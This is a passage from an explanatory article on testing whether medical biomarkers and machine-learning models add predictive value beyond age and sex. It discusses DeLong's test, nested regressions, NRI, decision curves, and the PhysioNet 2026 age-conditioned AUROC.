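Adding a curve does not always help. When Brown and colleagues used personal data to separate ADHD of either type from no ADHD, classifiers based on linear, quadratic and cubic functions all scored between 74.4% and 74.5%. But a curve adds only one coefficient, and its size is estimated from the data. In a very small study, even a few extra terms can make a baseline less accurate on new people, so it makes sense to choose the terms before looking at the results.

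### The same folds, tuning and metric

The baseline and the biomarker should be tested on the same patients with the same validation method. If a team tests the biomarker with five-fold cross-validation but takes the figure for age from another paper, the difference may come from the patients or the validation method. *Leakage-Safe Empirical Benchmarking of EEG-Based Machine Learning Pipelines for Dementia Classification* (2026) avoids this problem when comparing a new EEG method with versions of older ones. It uses the same leave-one-subject-out test for all of them, combines each person's results by the same rule, and selects features in the same way within the training data. In this test, one older combination of EEG measures correctly classified 55 of 65 people as having Alzheimer's disease or not. The same procedure works for a baseline of age and sex.

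Equal treatment also applies to tuning, the choice of model and settings. The Alberta team trained five kinds of classifier on its personal data to distinguish people with ADHD from those without it. Four had accuracies of about 74%, while the fifth labelled everyone healthy and scored 64.2%. If the team had tried only the fifth, it would have concluded that personal data were useless. A group that tries 50 versions of its network and one version of its baseline gives the network 49 extra chances to do well by luck, unless it makes the final comparison on people whose data it didn't use to choose the version.

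The metric can also change which method looks better. Johns Hopkins won the ADHD-200 prize with a method that correctly classified 94% of typically developing children but found only 21% of the cases, according to the prize citation in Simply Statistics' *Caffo + Ninjas = Awesome* (2011), which gives a balanced accuracy of about 58%. The organisers praised the method's low rate of false alarms, but as in the lung-clot example, calling everyone healthy would have done even better by that measure.

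### Simple features, shuffled labels and untrained networks

A demographic baseline tests only whether patient demographics could explain a model's accuracy. Other controls test whether that accuracy depends on the model's size or training. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) applied several of these controls to five EEG foundation models, including REVE. Zare froze each model's weights and trained a small classifier on its outputs.

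The hardest test used 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul, from people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The AUROC, averaged over the three groups, ranged from 0.527 to 0.677 for the foundation models. Simple features that EEG researchers have used for decades, such as the share of the signal's power in each frequency band, reached 0.734. The public data do not identify every patient with more than one recording, so some patients may appear in both the training and test sets. But the simple features also beat REVE, 0.717 to 0.565, on 172 test recordings that the hospital's team had marked as free of overlap with the training patients.

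In a smaller dataset of 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy controls, whether REVE beat the baseline depended on which features the baseline used. REVE's AUROC of 0.828 was higher than that of the simple features, at 0.806, but lower than that of a larger set that included measures of coordination between electrodes, at 0.835. On the Seoul recordings, however, the larger set did slightly worse than the simple one with the same classifier, so Zare compared each foundation model with whichever set had done better on that task. The result also depended on the unit of analysis. REVE beat the simple features when each four-second stretch of EEG counted separately, but scored lower, at 0.867 against 0.878, when each person received one score.

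The untrained-network control replaces the trained network with one that has random weights and keeps everything else the same. If the result is as good, the initial training contributed nothing to it. On the Seoul recordings, an untrained REVE scored higher than the trained one (0.667 versus 0.570). Training did seem to help REVE distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, where the trained network scored 0.767 and untrained ones averaged 0.574.

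For the shuffled-label control, researchers reassign the diagnoses at random among the participants, then train and test again. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5, something is wrong with the procedure. Zare did this 100 times with BIOT, another of the five models, on the 65 people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.073, and none reached the real value of 0.836. The real result counts as one more arrangement of the labels, so the p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. With a standard deviation that large, an AUROC of 0.6 would be unremarkable in a study of this size even if the EEG contained no information about the diagnosis.

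A noisy copy of age would pass the shuffled-label control. Shuffling the diagnoses breaks their link with both age and disease, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 whether the features track age or disease. Zare's controls do not include a baseline of age and sex, so some of the 0.734 for the simple features may come from age.

Freezing the models' weights may also understate what they can do. In *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (2026), REVE scored 72.7% at separating people with Alzheimer's disease from controls after further training of the whole network. LEAD, which was pretrained on Alzheimer's recordings, scored 77.2% with only its final classifier trained. These scores support the claim that EEG predicts the diagnosis. Showing that it does so by detecting the disease would require knowing how well age and sex alone predict the diagnosis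 in the same people.

### Voice and video in Alzheimer's disease

Few developers publish a demographic baseline alongside their own result. *Enhancing Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (Ham, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a test that uses a microphone and a webcam. Participants at a hospital in Seoul counted backwards from 305 to 285, described a photograph and followed a red dot across a screen. A separate network produced a probability for each task, and the final score was the average of the three. Of the 128 participants, 76 agreed to be on video. Of those 76, 26 were in the Alzheimer's group, which also included people with mild cognitive impairment.

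| Input | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.794 | 0.681 to 0.895 |
| Voice and video | 0.890 | 0.783 to 0.967 |
| Voice, video, age and sex | 0.938 | 0.878 to 0.981 |

Ham and colleagues conclude that age and sex do not fully account for their model's performance. The table seems to bear this out, but the baseline is probably too low. Among the 76 people on video, the patients averaged 79.4 years, with a standard deviation of 6.6, and the controls 66.3, with a standard deviation of 8.8. If ages were normally distributed, the AUROC of age alone would be

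Φ(13.1 / √(6.6² + 8.8²)) = Φ(1.19) = 0.88.

For all 128 participants, the same calculation gives 0.86. Adding sex should raise these figures further, because 22 of the 26 patients on video were women, compared with 26 of the 50 controls. The baseline leaves out education, which also differed, at 9.3 years for the patients and 13.5 for the controls.

The other figures for the baseline suggest an error. Its accuracy of 67.19% is 86 out of 128, so it apparently covers all the participants, not just the 76 in the other two rows. Its sensitivity of 83.33% and specificity of 65.52% fit 10 of 12 patients and 76 of 116 controls, but the study had 51 patients and 77 controls. Swapping the predictions and the diagnoses in the calculation would produce nearly these figures. If that happened, the baseline found only about 10 of the 51 patients at its chosen cut-off.

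Age alone scores about 0.88, so the voice and video score of 0.890 is barely higher. Even without age as an input, the model could have inferred it from the voices and video. The result therefore gives little support to the claim that the test measures the disease process. The combined score of 0.938 gives more support to the claim that voice and video add something to age, but that evidence comes from 26 patients and needs a baseline fitted properly to the same 76 people.

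### Activity monitors in depression

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Motif clustering and digital biomarker extraction for free-living physical activity analysis*, compared wrist-worn activity monitors with age and sex in 23 people with depression and 32 without. They cut each day's record into half-hour pieces, grouped pieces with similar shapes into six patterns, and summarized each pattern with two numbers. They then left out one person at a time, classified each of that person's days, and took a majority vote. These are the results for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its inputs as independent within each group:

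| Input | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Activity, age and sex | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Activity is hardly more accurate than age and sex, classifying 37 people correctly instead of 35. Its sensitivity is twice as high, since it detects 16 of the 23 patients instead of 8, but it also produces 11 false alarms among the 32 healthy people instead of 5. Someone screening for depression might accept six more false alarms to find eight more patients, while someone choosing people for a treatment with serious side effects might not.

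A more lenient cut-off can also raise sensitivity and lower specificity, even if the model has no better information than the baseline. It would have raised the baseline's sensitivity too. Comparing AUROCs, which do not depend on a cut-off, would help to separate the effect of the cut-off from that of better information.

The baseline was again weaker than it could have been. Liang and Wang recorded age only as whether a person was between 40 and 69, so age and sex together could distinguish only four groups. They also chose the number of activity patterns partly by how well the resulting biomarkers classified the participants, an advantage the baseline did not have.

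They write that models with activity biomarkers consistently outperformed the baseline, but this depends on the classifier. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, accuracy rose from 0.62 for age and sex to 0.71 for activity and 0.75 for both. With a single decision tree, it fell from 0.64 to 0.62. The advantage was clearer in a second dataset, of 22 people with schizophrenia and 32 without, where activity had a higher accuracy than age and sex with all five classifiers. With naive Bayes, it reached 0.83, compared with 0.72 for age and sex.

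## Testing whether the biomarker adds anything to age

Developers can test whether a biomarker score ranks patients better than age does, or whether age and the score together rank them better than age alone. Only the second test measures incremental value, and the two tests can give different results. For example, a score might respond to a sign of disease that is unrelated to age within each group, and separate patients from controls by half a standard deviation. Its AUROC would be Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64, well below the 0.76 for age in the earlier worked example. A doctor who used both would still rank patients better than one who used age alone.

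Apart from sampling error, a score that predicts better than age must also add something to age, because the best combination of the two predicts at least as well as the score alone. This holds only if the baseline captures the full relationship between age and risk, including any curve.

### Does the score beat age?

Both AUROCs come from the same people, so the comparison should be paired. The usual method is a test that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. For each patient, it takes the share of controls who rank lower, counting a tie as half, once by the biomarker and once by age, and subtracts the second from the first. For each control, it does the same with the share of patients who rank higher. The average of either set of differences is δ, the difference between the two AUROCs. If the differences have variance s₁² among the n₁ patients and s₀² among the n₀ controls,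 then

standard error of δ = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), and z = δ / standard error.

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The three patients in the earlier example are aged 81, 74 and 66, and the three controls are 70, 66 and 58. The shares of controls that the patients outrank by age are 1, 1 and ½, counting a tie as half. If a biomarker ranks every patient above every control, except that the 70-year-old control scores higher than the 81-year-old patient, the shares become ⅔, 1 and 1. The differences are −⅓, 0 and ½, and their average is 0.056. Among the controls, only the 66-year-old's share of higher-ranked patients changes, rising by ⅙. The standard error is 0.25 and z is 0.22. Six people are too few for the normal approximation, but the steps are the same with 600.

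The paired bootstrap tests the same thing by resampling. A computer draws at random from the patients and controls separately, allowing repeats, until each group reaches its original size. It keeps each person's age and score together, recalculates both AUROCs and subtracts one from the other. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. If people contributed several recordings, the computer has to draw all of a person's recordings together, or the interval will be too narrow.

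Both methods assume that the model is fixed and that the test patients were not used to train it. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013) simulated pairs of fixed models with equal AUROCs in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*. DeLong's test found a false difference in 4.4% to 5.4% of simulations, close to the intended 5%.

Cross-validation breaks these conditions because each fold has its own model, and each person's data help train the models that score people in other folds. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with equal expected performance on an ecological dataset. DeLong's test on ten-fold cross-validated scores found a difference in 21% of comparisons, and in 77% when the cross-validation was repeated 30 times. Of the 210 biomedical studies reviewed in the paper, 204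 used tests that ignore the dependence between folds.

One proposed test, SHARP, divides the people into two halves, cross-validates within each half and repeats this with new divisions. No one is in both halves, so the difference between their results shows how much chance affects the comparison. The drawback is that each model trains on less than half the data. DeLong's test is also valid on a single held-out test set, though in a small study the result may depend heavily on who is in that set.

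Even a valid comparison with age can mislead. With 100 patients and 100 controls, the noisy copy of age would perform significantly worse than age on DeLong's test in only about half of studies. In the other half, its developers could report that it performed about as well as age, although it adds nothing to age.

### Does age plus the score beat age alone?

To measure incremental value, researchers fit two logistic regressions to the same test patients:

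log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁A

log(p / (1 − p)) = c₀ + c₁A + c₂S,

where p is the probability of disease, A is age and S is now the biomarker's score. The models are nested, because the first is the second with c₂ set to zero. Each regression gives every person's actual diagnosis a probability, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is its log-likelihood, ℓ. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁). If the score adds nothing, this follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples and exceeds 3.84 in 5% of studies. The Wald test, which divides the estimate of c₂ by its standard error, gives nearly the same answer in large samples.

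The scores must come from patients the model never trained on. For patients it has memorised, the score is nearly a copy of the diagnosis, so adding it to age would give a very large likelihood-ratio statistic even if the model were useless on new patients. Developers should freeze the model, run it on held-out patients and fit both regressions to those patients' data. Each regression estimates only two or three coefficients, which the likelihood-ratio test accounts for.

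Both regressions should include sex and any nonlinear age terms. In *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance*, Pepe, Kerr and colleagues (2012) warn that the test may be invalid if the baseline has the wrong form. If risk peaks at 78 but the baseline assumes a steady rise, a score that only reflects how close a patient's age is to 78 could get a significant coefficient.

Small studies also produce too many false positives. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues simulated adding a useless marker to 15 existing ones. The likelihood-ratio test was significant in 10.3% of simulations with 30 patients and 60 controls, and in 5.5% with 480 people in each group. The problem should be smaller with a baseline of age and sex, which has far fewer coefficients.

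### The nested-model problem

Many researchers then calculate the AUROC of each fitted regression and compare the two with DeLong's test. The test is invalid when the same patients are used both to fit the regressions and to calculate the AUROCs, as Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) showed in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* and Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011) showed in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*.

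Seshan and colleagues found that two assumptions of DeLong's test fail when the scores come from fitted regressions. The first is that one person's score is independent of another's. A fitted score depends on coefficients estimated from everyone, and in one of their simulations the scores of different people had correlations of 0.4 to 0.5. The second is that a useless marker will lower the AUROC as often as it raises it. Because a regression gives the marker whichever sign fits the sample better, the AUROC usually rises, and it fell in only about 20% of their simulations.

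In simulations with 500 people and a useless marker, the z statistic from DeLong's test had a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.23, when it should have had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Values with so little spread almost never reach 1.96, so the test was typically significant in about one simulation in 5,000 instead of one in 20.

A larger sample does not solve this problem with DeLong's test, which assumes that the gain in AUROC is normally distributed. Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2015), in *Inferential Methods to Assess the Difference in the Area Under the Curve*, studied regressions whose coefficients maximise the AUROC. Near a maximum, small errors in the coefficients hardly change the AUROC, so the apparent gain from a useless marker shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people, instead of the usual 1/√n. However large the study, this gain is distributed as a weighted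 sum of chi-square variables.

Researchers who rely on DeLong's test can dismiss markers that work. Pepe and colleagues simulated a baseline with an AUROC of 0.70 and an independent marker with an AUROC of 0.60, in 100 patients and 900 controls. Testing the marker's coefficient detected its contribution in 91% of simulations, compared with 28% for DeLong's test. A bootstrap that refitted the regressions with and without the marker in every round detected it in 67%.

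Pepe and colleagues also proved that testing the score's coefficient is enough if the regressions have the right form. The notation p(A) means the risk given age, and p(A, S) means the risk given age and the score.

1. At any rate of false alarms, ranking by p(A, S) detects at least as many patients as any other rule based on age and the score, including ranking by p(A). If the two AUROCs are equal, detection rates must therefore be equal at every false-alarm rate.
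2. In that case, p(A) and p(A, S) have the same distribution across people, and so the same variance.
3. The variance of p(A, S) minus the variance of p(A) equals the average of (p(A, S) − p(A))². If this is zero, the two risks are the same for everyone, and the score adds nothing.

A significant coefficient therefore implies that the true AUROC rises. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011) argue in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* that requiring a second test to be significant as well only reduces the chance of detecting a real improvement. Researchers still need to estimate how large the improvement is.

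Pepe and colleagues give an example with 284 patients whom doctors had examined for a narrowed kidney artery. The baseline model combined age, body mass index and whether the doctor heard a rushing sound over the abdomen. Adding blood creatinine raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82, with p < 0.001 for creatinine's coefficient and p = 0.014 for DeLong's test. When they weakened creatinine by adding random noise, the p-values rose to 0.009 and 0.12, so only the coefficient test remained significant.

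Chen, Samuelson and colleagues blame the misuse of DeLong's test, not AUROC itself. They recommend fitting the formulas with and without the marker on training patients, then comparing them on separate test patients. Seshan and colleagues object that this does not test for incremental value either, because a useless marker does not produce equal AUROCs. Training gives the marker a small random coefficient, which adds noise to the combined score and slightly lowers the score's AUROC on new patients.

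Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. A hospital about to adopt a formula needs to know whether it, with its estimated coefficients, predicts the diagnosis better than age does in new patients, and DeLong's test can assess this. The coefficient test is the right one for the claim that the recording contains information beyond age, and it needs far fewer patients.

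DeLong's test is still commonly used to compare nested models. *A multimodal approach to early detection of anthracycline-induced cardiotoxicity* (2026) uses it to compare one heart measurement with the same measurement plus one or two others. *Association between the perivascular fat attenuation index and CCTA-defined anatomically significant left* (2026) applies it to fitted scores from 160 patients. A combination of markers had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.902 for C-reactive protein, the best single marker (p = 0.020). The paper describes the difference as small, which is more informative than the p-value.

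### How much a real signal adds

The score with an AUROC of 0.64 is independent of age within each group, so its standardised difference of 0.5 combines with age's difference of 1 as √(1² + 0.5²) = √1.25 = 1.118. The best combination has an AUROC of Φ(1.118/√2) = 0.785. The score therefore adds only 0.025 to age, even though it would rank a patient above a control of the same age 64% of the time. The same score adds more where age is a weaker predictor:

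| Standardised age difference | Age alone | Age and score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.138 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.691 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.928 | 0.006 |

Researchers should therefore report the AUROC for age alone as well as for the combination. If readers see only the combination's AUROC of 0.785, they will credit the biomarker with what age contributes. Reporting only the gain of 0.025 may lead them to dismiss a signal that is useful among people of similar age. In the example, at a cut-off that detects 80% of patients, age alone gives false alarms for 44% of controls and the combination for 39%.

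For equal numbers of patients and controls, the total number of people needed to detect the score's coefficient is approximately

N = 7.85 × (4 + d_A²) / d_S²,

where d_A and d_S are the standardised differences for age and the score. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Here N is 7.85 × 5 / 0.25 = 157, or about 80 patients and 80 controls. If only one person in ten had the disease, the study would need about 380 people. The patients used to train the model come on top of these.

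DeLong's test on a fixed formula would need about 660 people to detect the same gain. If the two AUROCs were measured in separate groups, the test would need about 5,300 people in each, because the variation that age and the combination share would no longer cancel out.

Most biomarker studies are smaller than this, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that a score adds nothing. With 100 patients and 100 controls, the gain of 0.025 has a standard error of about 0.016. A study that observed this gain would have a 95% interval from about −0.007 to 0.057, which includes both zero and twice the true gain. DeLong's test would miss the gain in about two-thirds of studies of this size, and the likelihood-ratio test would miss it in about one in eight. With 67 people, as in the COPD analysis, even the likelihood-ratio test would miss it more than half the time.

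To show that a biomarker adds nothing useful, researchers must choose the smallest worthwhile gain in AUROC in advance and show that the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below it. Heller and colleagues provide such an interval and a test of whether the gain exceeds a chosen minimum. The minimum should depend on the baseline, because a gain of 0.02 is harder to achieve when age alone already has an AUROC of 0.92.

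### Why the net reclassification index misleads

Some researchers find AUROC gains discouragingly small and report the net reclassification index (NRI), which Pencina and colleagues introduced in 2008. As *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (2025) explains, it rests on the idea that a good marker should raise the predicted risk of people with the disease and lower it for the rest. The original version counts moves between risk categories, such as low and high. The continuous version counts every change:

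NRI = 2 × (share of patients whose predicted risk rises − share of controls whose predicted risk rises).

In the worked example, adding the score to age raises the predicted risk of 60% of patients and 40% of controls. The continuous NRI is 0.39, which looks much more impressive than the AUROC gain of 0.025, but it is 0.39 in every row of the table, including the last, where the AUROC rises by only 0.006. The index gives a rise in predicted risk from 20% to 20.1% the same weight as a rise from 20% to 60%. For creatinine and kidney-artery narrowing, Pepe and colleagues calculated a continuous NRI of 0.54 and an AUROC gain of 0.04.

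The continuous NRI can also rise when a model has no new information. Suppose half the people have the disease, and a second model uses only age but squares the odds, which turns a risk of 60% into 69% and a risk of 40% into 31%. These predictions are overconfident, and they rank people in the same order as before, so the AUROC does not change. Yet the NRI is 0.77, about twice its value for the real signal.

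Significance tests for the Net Reclassification Improvement (NRI) are also unreliable. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* (2015) reports that even NRI values below 0.01 can be statistically significant, and that statisticians doubt the usual formula for the NRI's variance.

### Measuring clinical benefit with decision curves

Decision-curve analysis asks whether a model would lead to better decisions. It starts from a threshold, t, the risk at which a doctor and patient would choose to act. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (2024) gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The patient should then have the procedure if the risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The net benefit of a model among n people is

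net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

At a threshold of 20%, t / (1 − t) is ¼, so four false alarms cancel out one detected patient.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have the disease, and age and the score separate the groups as before. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of 0.

| Threshold | Act on everyone | Age alone | Age and score |
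|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 126 | 130 |
| 20% | 0 | 77 | 85 |
| 50% | −600 | 14 | 21 |

A decision curve plots these figures over a range of thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests reading the vertical axis as benefit and the horizontal axis as preference, because people who worry more about missing the disease will choose a lower threshold.

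At 20%, adding the score detects about four more patients and avoids about 16 false alarms, a combined benefit equivalent to detecting eight more patients. If the score requires a sleep study, the clinic has to do about 120 studies for each of these eight. That may be worthwhile for a treatable cancer but hard to justify for a condition with no effective treatment. The formula does not include the cost of the test, so someone has to weigh it separately.

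Unlike AUROC, net benefit depends on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. The winning formula in the sleep contest was age divided by 100. If doctors used the result as a probability and acted on anyone above a 20% threshold, they would act on everyone over the age of 20.

### Twenty-two models for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models to predict which patients with COVID-19 would deteriorate or die. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) tested 22 of them on 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital in London between February and April 2020, of whom 115 died. Most of the models combined routine measurements and blood tests in a simple formula, so few were learned biomarkers, but they can be compared with age in the same way.

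Age alone predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.76 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.81). None of the ten models designed to predict death had a higher AUROC. The best two, which both include age, also scored 0.76. The only two that leave out age scored lowest, at 0.60 and 0.58. One model combined C-reactive protein with whether the patient was 60 or older, and scored 0.72 for death within 12 days. The different time period may explain part of the shortfall, but reducing age to two categories probably also lowered its AUROC.

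Models that include age could still perform worse than age alone because their coefficients came from other patients. One model, developed in China, used age, sex and five blood tests. It had an AUROC of 0.70 and a calibration slope of 0.29, where 1 is ideal and lower values mean the predicted risks are too extreme.

Gupta and colleagues then drew decision curves, after recalibrating every model to the London patients so that poor calibration would not lower its net benefit. No model for predicting death had a consistently higher net benefit than age. The best single predictor of deterioration (needing breathing support or dying) was oxygen saturation on arrival, with an AUROC of 0.76. The two best models reached 0.78 over shorter periods, but none had a consistently higher net benefit than oxygen saturation.

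Gupta and colleagues conclude that none of the models offered incremental value over age or oxygen saturation alone. Their analysis supports a narrower conclusion, because they compared each model with these predictors but did not test whether adding a model to either one would improve predictions. The comparison was enough for a hospital deciding whether to replace age with one of these scores. But a blood test used in one of the weaker models might still have helped to distinguish between patients of the same age.

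## Comparing patients of the same age

A regression can measure incremental value only if it describes the effect of age correctly. Developers can avoid this requirement by comparing each patient only with controls of the same age. Age cannot help a model rank two people of the same age, so any success has to come from something else. The George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge 2026 switched to this approach halfway through, after age divided by 100 had ranked first.

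### The first phase of the sleep contest

The contest gave teams one night of polysomnography per patient and basic facts such as age, sex and body mass index. Teams had to predict whether the patient would later receive a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or dementia. According to PhysioNet, the recordings came from five American institutions, including Stanford University and Kaiser Permanente. Three supplied the training data, one the validation data and one the test data. The institutions are identified only by codes. Teams never saw the validation or test data. They submitted code, and the organisers trained it and returned a validation score.

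In the first phase, from February to April, teams predicted diagnoses made three to seven years after the sleep study, and PhysioNet scored the predictions by AUROC. Zhang (2026), in *Questions about EEG channel labels and demographics label distribution*, counted 311 patients with a later diagnosis in the public training set and 311 without one. The organisers told indie Cha (2026), in *EEG acquisition hardware per site*, that they had balanced this set to keep the files small but left the hidden sets unbalanced. The balancing could not have affected the winning formula, which used no training data and scored 0.817 on the validation set.

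The organisers regarded the first phase as a trial run. When Ivan H (2026) asked about the metric in *Scoring metrics for this year's challenge*, they confirmed that it was AUROC and said that the data and the metric would probably change. They also asked teams to report anything interesting about either, but said they might already know about it or have done it deliberately.

On June 3, 2026, the PhysioNet Challenge announced new labels, new data and metrics that take age into account (*Launching the official phase of the PhysioNet Challenge 2026*).

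| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Time from sleep study to diagnosis | 3 to 7 years | 1 to 6 years |
| Public training data | 622 recordings, half from people with a later diagnosis | 6,600 recordings, 7.5% from people with a later diagnosis |
| Main metric | AUROC | Age-conditioned AUROC |

The organisers also updated the hidden validation and test sets, so scores from the two phases are not directly comparable. A team's AUROC could have fallen between April and August because its model became worse or because the new labels were harder to predict.

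In the second phase, a patient counted as positive if they had two diagnoses at least a week apart, the first between one and six years after the sleep study. Negative patients, called controls below, had at least six years of follow-up and no such diagnosis at any time. The scoring left out everyone else.

### Age-conditioned AUROC

The age-conditioned AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control whose age differs by no more than two years. In symbols,

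age-conditioned AUROC = P(Sᵢ > Sⱼ, given that |Aᵢ − Aⱼ| ≤ 2),

where S is the score, A is age, i is a patient and j is a control. Ties usually count as half.

Suppose a study has three patients, aged 79, 72 and 66, and five controls, aged 78, 72, 67, 65 and 57. They form 15 pairs. A model gives the patients scores of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.31, and the controls scores of 0.66, 0.50, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.12. It ranks the patient higher in 10 pairs, so its ordinary AUROC is 0.67. Age alone has an AUROC of 0.70. Only four of the pairs are within two years:

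| Patient's age and score | Control's age and score | Result for the model | Result for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79, 0.62 | 78, 0.66 | 0 | 1 |
| 72, 0.58 | 72, 0.50 | 1 | ½ |
| 66, 0.31 | 67, 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 66, 0.31 | 65, 0.28 | 1 | 1 |

The model is right in two of the four pairs, so its age-conditioned AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than chance. The 57-year-old control does not affect the result because no patient is close to that age.

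Age still scores 2.5 out of 4, or 0.63, in this tiny example. In a large study it would be closer to 0.5 but still slightly above it, because an age gap of up to two years is still a gap. In the earlier worked example, with patients averaging 72 years and controls 64, the odds of disease rise by a factor of e^0.125, or 1.13, with each year of age. In pairs one year apart, the patient is therefore the older person 53% of the time, and in pairs two years apart, 56% of the time. Widening the band lets in more pairs, but also more of the effect of age:

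| Largest age difference allowed | Share of pairs used | AUROC of age within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 0.52 |
| 2 years | 11% | 0.53 |
| 5 years | 27% | 0.58 |
| 10 years | 51% | 0.64 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.76 |

For the noisy copy of age from the same example, the AUROC falls from 0.71 across all pairs to 0.50 within the two-year band. The copy's random errors are much larger than two years, so within the band it is little better than chance at identifying the older of two people.

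How ties are scored matters more here than for ordinary AUROC, because people in a narrow age band often have exactly the same age. PhysioNet's written formula uses "greater than or equal to", which counts a tie as a full win. If ages are in whole years, age alone would then score about 0.64 in the worked example, compared with 0.54 if ties counted as half a win and 0.44 if they counted as losses. A model that gave every patient the same score would get a perfect 1.0 under the written formula. Anyone who reuses the contest's scoring code can check how it handles ties by giving every patient the same score, which should produce 0.5.

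Nejedly and colleagues, whose formula prompted the discussion, write that a model using only age would score at chance on the new metric. *Fusion of Age-Residualized Engineered Sleep Features with Raw EEG* (Cha, Choi and Cho, 2026) says more cautiously, and more accurately, that the two-year band "substantially limits" the value of age.

### A reward for beating the age-specific rate

The contest's other new metric scores yes-or-no predictions. If p is the share of training patients of about the same age who later received a diagnosis, a correct positive prediction earns 1/p − 1 points, a correct negative prediction earns 1/(1 − p) − 1, and any mistake loses one point. PhysioNet averages the points over all patients.

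At an age where p is 5%, detecting a patient earns 19 points and clearing a control earns 0.05. Flagging everyone of that age earns 0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 1 = 0 on average, as does flagging no one. At an age where p is 25%, detecting a patient earns only 3 points. The reward is deliberately larger for younger patients, because a doctor is less likely to expect the disease at their age.

The average reward at any one age reduces to sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that uses only age scores 0 if the disease is as common at each age as it was in the training data. Unlike the age-conditioned AUROC, this metric depends on where a team sets its cut-off, so a model that ranks patients well can still score very low.

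### Scores in the second phase

The scores in the teams' conference papers come from the validation institution, where each team could try up to ten entries in the second phase. PhysioNet reserved the fifth institution for the final ranking, with one entry per team, and scheduled those results for late September 2026.

Nejedly and colleagues replaced their formula with a model that used the recordings. One network divided the night into sleep stages. The team used these to calculate 22 measures, such as the strength of slow waves in deep sleep, the number of spindles (short bursts of brain activity), and the average blood oxygen level. A random forest combined the measures with age. Its ordinary AUROC was 0.770, but its age-conditioned AUROC was only 0.554.

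Part of that remaining 0.054 could also come from age. If age alone had an AUROC of 0.77, and ages varied as they do in the training data, age would score about 0.53 within the two-year band. The team concluded that its predictions were still substantially correlated with age. The entry's 91% accuracy does not change this conclusion, because only 5% to 15% of the validation patients were later diagnosed, so calling everyone healthy would be about as accurate.

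Nejedly and colleagues do not conclude from the result that sleep recordings contain no information about cognitive impairment, and other teams did considerably better. Cha and colleagues averaged the predictions of two models, one using sleep measures with linear age trends subtracted and the other using the EEG directly. Saini, Thanaviratananich and Araujo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Multimodal Features Derived from Raw Polysomnography*, trained a network on 105 measures from each 30 seconds of the night. Xu (2026), in *Site-Aware Stacking for Cross-Center Cognitive Risk Modeling From Overnight Polysomnography*, combined models based on different groups of sleep measures.

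| Entry | AUROC | Age-conditioned AUROC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.022 |
| Cha and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.736 | 0.172 |
| Saini and colleagues | 0.758 | 0.696 | 0.125 |
| Nejedly and colleagues | 0.770 | 0.554 | 0.034 |

The entry from Nejedly and colleagues has a higher ordinary AUROC than the one from Saini and colleagues, but it performs far worse among people of similar age. The first-phase metric would have ranked them in the wrong order for anyone who wanted to know what can be learned from the recording.

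Xu's entry shows how much the reward depends on the cut-off. It was the best entry at ranking patients of similar age, but it classified only 38% of people correctly. At most 15% of the validation patients had a later diagnosis, so at least 47% of those tested must have received false alarms.

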